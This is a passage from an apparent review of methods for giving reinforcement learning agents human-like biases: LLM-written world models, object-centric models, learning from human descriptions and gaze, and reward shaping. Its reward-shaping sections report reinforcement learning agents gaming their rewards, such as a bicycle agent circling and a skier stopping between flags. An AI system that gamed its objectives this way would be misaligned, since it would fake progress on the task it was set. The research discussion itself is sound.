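### Language models that write the rules

VGDL can describe only a narrow set of games. Python can describe almost any game, but it allows too many programs for an agent to search one by one. Large language models can avoid this search by proposing a plausible program directly. A model could also predict each next state itself, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that calling it at every step is very slow. It is faster to have the model write the simulator once, as a "code world model", and then run the code.

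In *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025), an agent called TheoryCoder first takes up to ten random actions in a game. A language model, GPT-4o, uses the results and a short description of the game to write a Python function that predicts what each action will do. A planner uses this function to look for a winning sequence of moves. If the game does not respond as predicted, GPT-4o uses the mismatch to revise the code.

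TheoryCoder first plans a task as a series of high-level steps, such as "push a box into a hole", and then searches for the individual moves that carry out each step. The researchers wrote these high-level steps by hand for each game.

They compared TheoryCoder with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model released in 2024, which planned its moves without writing a simulator. Each had up to six attempts per level. In the table, a call is one request to a language model.

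| Game | Levels | Levels o1 solved | Calls, o1 | Calls, TheoryCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 5 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Push Boulders | 4 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 12 | 49 | 2 |
| Baba is You | 13 | 8 | 39 | 7 |

TheoryCoder solved every level, most of them without calling the language model, because the code from an earlier level still worked. It wrote a simulator for Baba is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around, and used it without revision to solve all 40 levels of another version of the game. Its hardest level required pushing rocks into "goop", which makes both disappear. The language model first wrote code that removed only the rocks, later made an irrelevant change, and got the rule right on the fourth call.

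These comparisons partly measure planning ability. In Baba is You, Ahmed and colleagues also gave o1 the correct simulator code and the high-level plan that would win, and it still failed four of the 13 levels. Much of TheoryCoder's success is therefore due to its conventional search algorithm. In Sokoban and Push Boulders, the first version of the simulator was already correct. Ten random moves can hardly reveal everything about boxes and holes, so some of that knowledge probably came from the written description or from the language model's training data.

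### Many small rules instead of one big program

The games that TheoryCoder played are deterministic and take place on a grid. Atari games are messier, and a single program for a whole game soon becomes hard to write and repair. In *PoE-World* (2025), Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues have a language model write hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, and combine their predictions:

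$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o$ is an observation, $p_i$ is the prediction of program $i$, and $\theta_i$ is a weight that depends on how well the program fits the data. Suppose the player has three possible velocities. One program predicts that pressing left gives the player a velocity of −2, and another predicts that a player against a wall has a velocity of 0. Each program gives its predicted velocity a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two 0.1. If the first program has a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 3, the scores are $0.8 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0008$ for −2, $0.1 \times 0.8^3 = 0.0512$ for 0, and $0.1 \times 0.1^3 = 0.0001$ for the third velocity. Dividing by their sum gives a probability of 98% that the player does not move. A program that does not apply gives every velocity the same probability,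 so it has no effect on the result.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can't score until they climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. The system received a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each game, then played for at most 3,000 steps. WorldCoder, an earlier system in which a language model writes one program for the whole game, started from the same demonstrations.

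| Agent | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17 | 0 |

PoE-World learned far faster than PPO, which needed more than a million steps to overtake it at Pong. But its Pong score of −12.3 is still a heavy defeat, about as bad as the beginners' results in the HackAtari study. The 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge are for collecting a key, which the planner managed in only five of nine attempts, and in two without extra rules that excluded physically impossible scenes. In the same game, the model predicted the whole next observation correctly for only 31% of random frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

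WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge was under 100 lines long and allowed the player to fly. PoE-World's had more than 4,000 lines and captured how ladders and platforms limit movement. Both systems used Python and received lists of objects, so breaking the theory into small causal rules, as PoE-World did, seems to have helped in itself. The object lists were a serious limitation, however. OCAtari, the tool that extracts objects from Atari games, was not reliable enough to use without manual corrections for each game, so the researchers tested only two.

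More recent systems use code in other ways. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the rules of a visual world in a program, and a video model turns the program's state into realistic images. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, skip learning the theory. They had a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, read a task's source code and write a policy as an ordinary program, which it could then run and revise to fix errors. On tasks that included combat in the strategy game StarCraft, grid puzzles and simulated control, the resulting policies matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with much less experience, and some tasks needed no trial and error.

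The researchers also tested coding agents without the source code and found that reading it helped. The results with source code are therefore a useful upper limit for theory-based agents, since no learned theory can be more accurate than the code that runs the game. Outside simulations, though, agents seldom have source code to read.

### Learning objects and their interactions from pixels

Another approach keeps the idea of objects and interactions but lets neural networks learn the details. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides each object's description into constant properties $c$, such as colour or mass, and changing ones $d$, such as position. Leaving out random noise, object $i$ changes according to

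$$d^i_{t+1} = f_{\text{self}}(d^i_t, c^i, a_t) + \sum_{j \in N_t(i)} f_{\text{inter}}(d^i_t, d^j_t, c^j)$$

The first function describes what the object does when nothing interacts with it. The second adds the effect of each object $j$ interacting with it at that moment. This second function serves the same purpose as EMPA's collision rules, but a network learns it from images. The system also plans in terms of interactions. To move a kettle to the stove, it first brings the robot arm and the kettle together, then the kettle and the stove. On simulated robot tasks, the system learned faster and generalised better than other world models.

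It is less clear that the objects themselves are responsible for such gains. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes STICA, an agent that learns to divide an image into objects, predicts how they will change and gives more attention to those that matter for the next action. On eight tasks in which a simulated robot moves among obstacles, STICA averaged 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3. On the simplest task, however, DreamerV3 scored 19.1 and STICA 13.6.

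Nishimoto and Matsubara then removed STICA's components one at a time on two of the tasks. STICA with just its object-centric world model did only slightly better than TWM, an agent that models the scene as a whole. The mechanism for attending to relevant objects made a much larger difference. They call this mechanism "causal", but point out that it detects which objects the decision depends on and does not perform causal inference in the statistical sense.

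Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) report a similar result in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*. Their agent, ObjectZero, is based on EfficientZeroV2, which plans with a learned model of the whole scene, but they rebuilt that model around objects. ObjectZero did about as well as EfficientZeroV2 on two robot tasks. ObjectZero also depended on a vision system they had trained beforehand, and they consider finding objects in realistic scenes a major obstacle.

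### How much of the gain comes from a matching language?

EMPA's designers wrote its theories in the same language as the games, so the candidates always included the correct theory or one close to it, and the agent only had to find that theory. Piriyakulkij and colleagues make this point when they describe EMPA and a similar system as doing well on benchmarks "co-designed" with their languages. EMPA may therefore succeed more because its theories fit these particular games than because they are human-like.

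The comparison with deep agents cannot settle this. DDQN received pixels, had no built-in knowledge of objects, and took many of its early actions at random. The share of random actions fell gradually over the first 100,000 steps, while people usually finished a game within 1,000 steps. DDQN would have looked slow to learn next to almost any agent that began with useful knowledge. Tsividis and colleagues say they do not regard the deep agents as a serious account of how people learn.

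EMPA's ablations do not show how much its success depends on the language of its theories, because they changed how the agent explored and planned but never that language. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in "environments that do not so closely match the agent's hypothesis space". A matching language does not guarantee success. In Sokoban, one of the 90 games, EMPA won a level in fewer than three of its ten runs.

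The later systems suggest that the general form of a human theory helps, but much less than EMPA's results imply. PoE-World beat WorldCoder with the same kind of input and the same programming language, so small causal rules about objects have some value in themselves. But when networks had to learn both the objects and the rules from images, an object-centric world model did little or no better than a model of the whole scene. Most of EMPA's thousandfold gain in efficiency therefore probably came from the object lists and the close match between its language and its games. The evidence is indirect, because the learned models also faced harder problems of vision and motor control.

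A direct test would be to run EMPA on games written in another language, with rules that its theories cannot express. For example, a block might be deadly only in one part of the screen, or an object might destroy others without touching them. If EMPA's efficiency fell only slightly, more of that efficiency could be attributed to the human-like parts of its theories. Giving DDQN the same object lists as EMPA would also help.

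People's assumptions also match video games, in a sense, because designers choose rules that human players can pick up. But people bring the same assumptions to Sokoban, Pong and an unfamiliar kitchen. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that researchers in practice design a separate set of possible theories for each domain, and that TheoryCoder reduces this problem without removing it.

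## Can human biases be learned from what people say and do?

EMPA's designers specified the form of a human theory by hand, so they had to decide in advance which assumptions mattered. Another approach is to train an agent on evidence of people's assumptions, such as their guesses, their descriptions of a task or where they look. The designer then doesn't need to know exactly what the assumptions are.

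Much of this work uses meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. The agent is usually a recurrent network, which adapts within a single task by remembering what it has seen so far. Training changes the network's weights slowly over many tasks, and the learned weights act as an inductive bias on the next one. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example of a network trained on many small sets of categories, all defined by shape. It should then expect shape to define a new category too.

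A designer might therefore hope that an agent trained on tasks people find natural will pick up the assumptions that make them natural.

### Boards with rules and boards without

In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) tested this with a tile game. The player sees a 7×7 grid with one red tile showing and the other 48 tiles hidden. Clicking a hidden tile reveals whether it is red or blue, and the player tries to find all the red tiles while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. Each arrangement of red tiles is one task.

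Simple rules generated the boards. A chain grows in a straight line in both directions from the first tile. A tree branches at right angles and never contains a two-by-two block of red tiles. A loop grows by adding such blocks. After each step, growth stops with probability one half.

To test whether players used these rules, the researchers needed similar-looking boards that the rules had not generated. They trained a small network to fill in one missing tile from the other 48, which it did with about 99% accuracy. Then they took a randomly coloured board, hid one tile, and coloured it red with the probability the network gave. They did this once for every tile, then repeated the whole pass until they had made 20 passes. The new boards matched the originals in their balance of red and blue, in how often neighbouring tiles agreed in colour, and in a similar count for groups of three.

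Fifty people played 24 boards each without training, half on the rule-made boards and half on the matched ones. The researchers also trained separate agents on each type for a million attempts and tested them on new boards. People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the rule-made boards than on the matched ones, while agents showed the opposite pattern (p < 0.0001 in both cases).

The first agents did worse than people on both the matched and the rule-made boards. Adding a convolutional layer, which builds in the assumption that nearby tiles belong together, made the agents better than people on the matched boards, but they still did worse on the rule-made ones. A general weakness at learning therefore does not explain the remaining gap.

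### Why a good score does not show that an agent learned the rule

The agents did reasonably well on new boards made by the rules, but this doesn't show that they knew the rules, because the new boards share the statistics of the old ones. Suppose a player has found three red tiles in a row, away from the edges, with eight hidden neighbours. If the board is a chain, only the two neighbours at the ends can be red. A player who knows the rule for chains clicks only those two, while one who knows only that red tiles cluster might click any of the eight. Both do better than a player who clicks at random across the whole board.

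In one chain that Kumar and colleagues examined, people stopped making mistakes once they had seen enough to recognise the chain, but agents kept clicking blue tiles. On rule-made boards in general, people's success rate rose from the first half of a game to the second, as one would expect if they identified a pattern and then followed it, while the agents' success rate fell.

This is the same problem as in the corridor, but with tasks instead of attempts. The training boards fit both "follow the rule" and "follow the statistics", so the network's own biases determine which one it learns.

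In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, the same group (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) ran a larger study with eight kinds of pattern, 800 people and four kinds of network, including a transformer. On average, people again did better on patterns made by rules, while all four networks did better on matched patterns made without rules. But the original recurrent agent did better on rule-made rectangles and crosses than on their matches, so networks can evidently learn some rules this way. People did not do significantly better on symmetric patterns than on their matches.

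A neural network generated the matched boards, so they may suit other neural networks for reasons unrelated to rules. The experiments clearly show that people and agents find different boards easy, but they are weaker evidence about why.

### Passing boards from person to person

In those studies the researchers picked the rules. Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) let people determine the boards in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*. They used a 4×4 grid of red and white tiles, which allows 65,536 boards. Each participant saw a board with one tile covered and chose the colour it should have if a very simple rule had produced the board. The answer became part of the board, which then went to the next person with a different tile covered. The 272 participants worked on 100 boards in parallel, and each board went through 15 full sweeps of its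 16 tiles, for a total of 24,000 guesses.

The procedure is called Gibbs sampling with people. It is the same one that produced the matched boards, with people in place of the network. If people have a prior $P$ over whole boards, they should call a covered tile red with probability

$$P(\text{red} \mid \text{rest}) = \frac{P(\text{red}, \text{rest})}{P(\text{red}, \text{rest}) + P(\text{white}, \text{rest})}$$

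A board with two tiles shows why this works. Suppose people give red-red and white-white a probability of 0.4 each, and the two mixed boards 0.1 each. If the visible tile is white, they should guess white for the covered one with probability $0.4/(0.4+0.1) = 0.8$. If many copies of the board start at red-white with the first tile covered, then after one guess 80% are white-white and 20% are still red-white. After a guess about the second tile, 64% are white-white, 16% white-red, 16% red-red and 4% red-white. With more guesses, the shares settle at 40% for each matching board and 10% for each mixed one, wherever the copies started. How often a board appears is therefore an estimate of its prior probability.

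*Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) describes this family of methods and notes that the result depends on assumptions, including that participants share a prior. Participants must also answer in proportion to their beliefs. In the two-tile example, if everyone always gave the likelier answer, red-white would turn into white-white at the first guess and stay there. The wording of the question also matters. Because participants had a "very simple rule" in mind, the boards reflect what people find simple, which may differ from what they expect to encounter.

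Kumar and colleagues kept the 500 most frequent boards (human boards). As before, they used a network to generate a matched set of machine boards from these.

### Turning the boards into words and programs

A new group of people described the human boards in enough detail for someone else to redraw them. Each board received 9 to 12 descriptions. Some people listed squares, and others used phrases such as "U shape". For comparison, the researchers generated text that listed only the row and column of every red tile. The language model RoBERTa then turned each description into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

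The researchers also represented the boards as programs, using DreamCoder, a system that searches for short programs. Each program drew a board with a pen that it could move forward, turn left or right, raise, or lower. It could also run a smaller program and then return the pen to where it had been. One version of DreamCoder could save frequently used code as new commands, which is called library learning, while the other had only the original commands. Each board's embedding came from the network that DreamCoder trains to predict which program will draw the board. Unlike the theories in the previous section, these programs only help train the agent, which does not plan with them.

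Boards that people described briefly also tended to have short programs when DreamCoder had a library. Without the library, the correlation was not significant, and the two correlations differed significantly (p = 0.0034). One of DreamCoder's saved commands drew the same U that people had named.

The agents trained on the human boards with the PPO algorithm and one additional objective. If $\psi$ is the embedding of the hidden board and $\hat\psi$ is the agent's prediction of it, training minimises

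$$L = L^{\text{PPO}} + c\,\cdot \text{MSE}(\hat\psi, \psi)$$

The first term is the usual policy loss. The second is the mean squared error of the prediction, with a weight $c$ that was tuned to about 0.49. The agent sees only the tiles it has uncovered, so to predict the embedding it has to guess the whole picture in the terms used by the description or program. If people call several boards a U, a network that can recognise a partly uncovered U makes smaller errors.

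### What each agent preferred

Kumar and colleagues trained 15 agents of each kind and tested them on new boards of both types. They counted the white tiles each agent uncovered and compared that count with the average for a simple player that clicks at random next to known red tiles. Lower scores are better. For example, if the simple player uncovers 4 white tiles on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, an agent that uncovers 1 scores $(1-4)/1.5 = -2$.

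The table shows which type of board each agent handled better.

| What the agent also had to predict | Better on | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | Machine boards | < 0.0001 |
| The board itself (autoencoder) | Neither | 0.252 |
| Text listing coordinates | Machine boards | 0.0016 |
| People's descriptions | Human boards | < 0.0001 |
| Programs without a library | Neither | 0.11 |
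| Programs with a library | Human boards | < 0.0001 |

People did better on the human boards than on the machine boards (p < 0.0001). The baseline agent did better on the machine boards, even though it had trained only on human boards. The review *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) calls this result "quite astonishing". In the 2020 study, by contrast, each agent had trained on the type of board it was tested on.

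Predicting the board itself improved the agent's play on human boards compared with the baseline (p < 0.001), so some of the benefit comes from having any useful second objective. But only two objectives made agents prefer the boards that people prefer. The agent that predicted people's descriptions also scored highest on the human boards.

Language alone can't explain this pattern, since the lists of coordinates were in English and had no such effect, while DreamCoder's programs worked and contained no English. The two successful objectives both use abstraction, describing a board through reusable concepts like lines and shapes, which makes the description shorter. As a further check, the researchers trained agents to predict embeddings from an ordinary network that had learned to fill in missing tiles. These agents improved on both types of board, with no special gain on the human ones.

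The evidence for abstraction is good but not conclusive. RoBERTa learned from ordinary prose and may be poor at distinguishing lists of coordinates. If so, the synthetic text failed because its embeddings carried little information. Testing synthetic text that includes words for shapes would distinguish this explanation from abstraction. Kumar and colleagues think such text could work, and that the hard part would be choosing the right concepts.

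### Human-like and better are different targets

Agents counted as human-like if they did well where people do well and badly where people do badly. Predicting people's descriptions made the agent more human-like in both respects, improving its play on human boards (p < 0.0001) and worsening it on machine boards (p = 0.021) compared with the baseline. An engineer who wanted high scores on both kinds of board would see the second effect as a drawback and might choose the autoencoder.

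The no-free-lunch theorems suggest that some drawback of this kind is hard to avoid. When the uncovered tiles fit both a tidy board and an irregular one, an agent that always assumes the board is tidy does worse whenever it is irregular. The bias helps overall only if tidy boards are more common, and the experiment does not show how common they are outside it.

Agents trained only to earn reward can succeed at a task while moving in ways that no person would. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) describes agents that act by combining segments of recorded human behaviour. Judges watched one video of a person and one of an agent and had to say which was the person. They mistook these agents for people more often than they did the other agents.

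The 2022 study also leaves open whether a human-like agent copes better when a game changes. Both sets of boards followed the same rules, so the study did not test a change like the stopped cars in Freeway.

### Does the network acquire a prior or only a good start?

Researchers have examined a similar method more closely in language learning. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) begin with a Bayesian model whose prior favours simple languages. They sample many artificial languages from this prior and train a network on the task of learning them. The network should then have a similar prior when it learns a new language.

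Tarshish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* that McCoy and Griffiths's method gives the network only favourable starting weights. A real prior keeps weighing against unlikely hypotheses however long learning lasts, but nothing in the method does this once the network starts on a new language. McCoy and Griffiths's networks made between 6 and 15 passes through each language's examples. When Tarshish and colleagues let training continue, the networks began to overfit and their predictions for new strings got worse.

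The critics also found that the test had been too easy. One of the languages consists of a number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on 1,000 examples, none with more than 16 a's, the network scored perfectly on the 25 most frequent strings. It also correctly predicted where strings with up to 38 a's should end, but failed on longer ones. Training on 100,000 examples raised this limit only to 45. The Bayesian learner has no such limit, because it finds the rule. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, also judge the original conclusion premature.

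For a reinforcement learning agent, the difference would matter most when a shortcut earns slightly more reward than the intended rule, as it may in Pong. An agent that only starts near the intended rule could drift away from it with enough training. An extra term in the loss, like the one Kumar and colleagues used, keeps pulling the agent toward the rule throughout training.

Training on many tasks may sometimes produce human-like preferences without any human data. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) reports this for a vision model that had to adapt to new rules about images from a few observations. If that holds more widely, the variety of tasks may explain part of the effect that Kumar and colleagues attributed to people's descriptions.

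### Learning from where people look

People can't easily describe what they attend to in a fast game, but an eye tracker can record where they look. Most studies that use gaze train agents by imitation, in which a network learns to copy a human player's actions without using reward. Networks trained by imitation can also learn shortcuts. For example, if a dashboard light shows when the driver is braking, a network can learn to brake whenever the light is on and ignore the traffic.

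Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded 1,160 minutes of expert play on 15 Atari games together with the players' gaze. They turned the gaze into a mask that is bright where the player was looking and fades for moments further in the past or future. The loss has the same form as in the board experiments:

$$L = L_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda \cdot \text{MSE}(m, g)$$

Here $g$ is the gaze mask and $m$ is a map of which parts of the picture most strongly activate the network's last convolutional layer. The network needs no eye tracker when it plays.

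The researchers also deliberately created a shortcut by making versions of the games that displayed the player's previous action on the screen. A network can copy most of a person's play just by repeating that action. Gaze training raised scores over plain imitation by an average of 13.0% on the normal games and 27.1% on the versions with the shortcut. It didn't help in every game, and it recovered only part of the score lost to the shortcut. In Demon Attack, displaying the previous action cut plain imitation's score from 734 to 263, and gaze training raised it to 437.

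The gain was larger where there was a shortcut to avoid, as one would hope from a human bias. But a network can learn only where to look from gaze. Like the Pong agents, it could look at the ball and still follow the opponent's paddle. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their method is not designed for shortcuts in time, where a network learns to repeat its recent actions.

The largest recent test uses real robots. For *GazeAct* (2026), Pani, Yuan and colleagues had 20 people operate a robot remotely while watching its camera picture, and collected 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. They trained a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, and penalised it when its attention $S$ differed from the operator's gaze $G$:

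$$\lambda \sum_j G_j \log \frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The sum runs over small patches of the image. Suppose the operator's gaze falls 80% on a cup and 20% on the robot's hand. If the policy spreads its attention evenly over four patches, the sum is 0.89. If it gives the cup 60% and the hand 20%, the sum falls to 0.23. Average success rose from 48.1% to 58.6% across 18 real tasks and from 57.9% to 69.6% on a set of simulated tasks.

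Pani and colleagues found that gaze works best as a soft bias, which supports an earlier result in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026). With a small penalty, the policy can still attend to something useful the operator did not look at.

In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) trained reinforcement learning agents on six Atari games, hiding everything outside the area where a model predicted that people would look. The agents performed poorly in all six games. People also use information from parts of the screen they aren't looking at. In the racing game Enduro, for example, they watch the distant road but still need to know where their own car is.

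Krauss and Yairi had more success with a mask based on what people did. They trained a network to find the parts of the screen that best predict a human player's next action, and let an agent see mainly those parts. The agent averaged 1.10 on a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent that sees the whole screen scores 1, but with three training runs per game, the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.238). The successes with gaze therefore come mainly from imitation, where the network is already copying people, and it is uncertain how much gaze would help an agent that learns from reward.

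### What the human data cost

The descriptions of 500 tiny boards cost \$1,844, or about \$3.70 per board. Even a slightly larger 7×7 grid has about 560 trillion possible boards, so people could describe only a tiny fraction of them. Atari screens are larger still, with tens of thousands of pixels. Kumar and colleagues suggest asking people only about the most informative cases, or training a model on their descriptions to write more. Using programs instead avoids paying people for descriptions, but someone has to design a suitable set of commands for each new domain.

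Training a model to extend a small amount of human data has worked for images. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) fitted a teacher model to an existing collection of judgements in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. They then had the teacher judge a much larger set of pictures and trained other vision models on the results. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruits of similar colour or texture, but after this training it placed them near other animals. Given a single labelled example of each category, the retrained models classified new pictures more accurately in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs chosen because computers tend to get them wrong. The study did not involve training an agent, but an agent could use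 such a model to process images, much as SegDAC uses a ready-made detector.

Pooling people's answers also hides the differences between them. The 272 people who passed boards along produced a single prior, which may not be exactly right for any of them. *PriorProbe* (Yan, Chater and Sanborn, 2026) uses a related sampling method to recover one person's prior at a time, in this case about which emotions faces express. Combining a person's prior with a standard network improved its predictions of how that person would judge ambiguous faces, without reducing its accuracy on the true labels. However, each person has to complete their own sampling session.

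## Can people or language models supply the bias through rewards and subgoals?

Someone who knows how a task works can pass that knowledge to an agent by writing a rule that rewards it for making progress. This is called reward shaping, and it adds intermediate rewards to guide learning towards a distant goal.

An agent rewarded for subgoals can achieve them without reaching the final goal, like a chess program that captures pieces but loses the game. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point.

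### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that is higher for more promising states. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the task's own reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount rate.

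Consider a chain of three states: start, middle and goal. Reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the attempt, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The designer sets each state's potential to minus the number of steps left, which gives −2, −1 and 0. The added rewards are then:

- start to middle: $0.9 \times (-1) - (-2) = 1.1$
- middle to goal: $0.9 \times 0 - (-1) = 1$
- middle back to start: $0.9 \times (-2) - (-1) = -0.8$

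An agent that walks straight to the goal collects $1.1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2$ in added reward. If it goes back to the start once on the way, it collects $1.1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.81 \times 1.1 + 0.729 \times 1$, which is also 2. Writing out the sum for the direct route shows why:

$$[\gamma\Phi(\text{middle}) - \Phi(\text{start})] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(\text{goal}) - \Phi(\text{middle})] = \gamma^2\Phi(\text{goal}) - \Phi(\text{start})$$

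The middle state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. On a longer route, the potential of every state between the first and the last cancels in the same way, which makes the total a telescoping sum. The task's own reward is still worth 0.9 on the direct route and 0.729 after the detour, so the direct route is better by 0.171 with or without shaping.

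Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every step forward and nothing for a step back. The direct route earns $1 + 0.9 \times (1 + 1) = 2.8$. But an agent that moves back and forth between start and middle forever earns $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \dots = 1/(1 - 0.81)$, or about 5.3, so it does better by never reaching the goal. Under the potential-based rule, moving back and forth is worth 2, while going to the goal is worth 2.9.

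Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this works in general. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best return an agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Shaping changes it to

$$Q^*_{\text{shaped}}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the best action in each state stays the best. As Klassen points out, the same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. In tasks that end, the final states must have a potential of zero.

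### What the guarantee leaves open

A potential acts much like an initial estimate of value. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that use Q-learning, an algorithm that stores an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ and corrects it after each step. One agent receives the shaping rewards, while the other receives only the ordinary rewards but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to its estimates. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections, and under almost all common rules for choosing actions they behave identically.

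This makes potential-based shaping a soft bias. If a shortcut and the intended rule both earn the full reward, both remain optimal after shaping, and the potential can affect only which one the agent learns.

A bonus of another form can favour the intended rule, but without the guarantee. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues gave agents an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. With this reward, an agent at the start of training hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, while a randomly acting agent without it needed about 2,230 steps to score. The trained agents did not rely on the opponent's paddle, probably because that paddle lags behind the ball and copying it earns slightly less of the bonus.

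The guarantee also doesn't mean the agent will learn faster. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that invariance results show only that shaping preserves the solution. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the task's own rewards.

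Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with a single opening, and could see only nearby cells. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. A third bonus also used the straight-line distance, but rewarded the agent for getting closer without penalizing it for moving away. The table gives averages over ten runs. "Early deaths" are the attempts that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million training steps.

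| Added reward | Success after training | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% |
| Bonus for getting closer, no charge for retreating | 0% | 7.7% |

The last agent moved in loops, as the three-state chain would suggest. The early deaths follow from the rule that final states have a potential of zero. All other states had negative potentials, so stepping into lava halfway along the route earned an added reward of about +0.5, while the best ordinary step earned about +0.12. Over a whole attempt, the added rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal, but an agent that has barely begun to learn responds to the rewards for individual steps.

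The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent to the opening, which agents without shaping often failed to find. The researchers calculated it from a map that the agent never saw. Even with this potential, 3 of 10 runs never learned the task when the grid had a wall instead of lava and the agent had a narrower field of view. All 10 runs without shaping learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation, but it was insufficient, and the cause remains unknown.

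### The skier who stopped between the flags

In the Atari game Skiing, the player steers down a slope through gates, each marked by two flags. The game takes away a few points at every step for time, but it rewards the player for the gates only at the end of the run. An agent has to work out which of its many moves earned that reward. People who have seen a ski race know that they should pass between the flags.

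Random play scores −17,098, and a human reference player scores −4,336. In experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, both pixel-based agents and SCoBots without human guidance scored −23,004, worse than random play. The researchers then added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance from the two flags of the next gate. The agent learned to stop between the flags, apparently because the reward for being there left it too little reason to continue.

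Delfosse and colleagues corrected this with a second reward, for speed. The guided SCoBots averaged −6,530, which the researchers describe as reaching human scores. This is 0.83 on the human-normalised scale, and the three training runs differed widely. The researchers also removed irrelevant concepts from the guided agents' input, so the rewards may not explain all of the improvement.

The knowledge that skiers pass between flags was correct from the start, but it was hard to express as a reward, because a person who says "go between the flags" assumes that the skier will keep going. Delfosse and colleagues also wrote a reward for Kangaroo, where the game's points favour something other than the rescue described in its instructions.

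### Subgoals and reusable skills

A subgoal is a state worth reaching on the way to the goal. People look for subgoals without being told to, as Dubey's players did when they fetched the key before going to the door. According to *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping To Improve Efficiency In Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021), subgoals are easier to get from people than full demonstrations, because a person needs to think of only a few important states and does not have to control the agent.

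Subgoals fit naturally into a potential. In one of the tasks from 1999 that Klassen describes, the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. If $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is a rough estimate of the steps the whole task takes, the potential is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

If $t$ is 40, the potential is −20 with two flags and −12 with three. Future rewards were not discounted in this task, so collecting the third flag earns a bonus of 8. The designer has to know the order of the flags but not the route between them.

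A subgoal can also mark the end of a reusable skill, which reinforcement learning researchers call an option. An option consists of a policy, the states in which the policy can start, and a condition for stopping. An agent that has learned to open a drawer can then plan with "open the drawer" as a single step. Reusing skills assumes that different tasks share parts, which people also rely on when they follow a new recipe.

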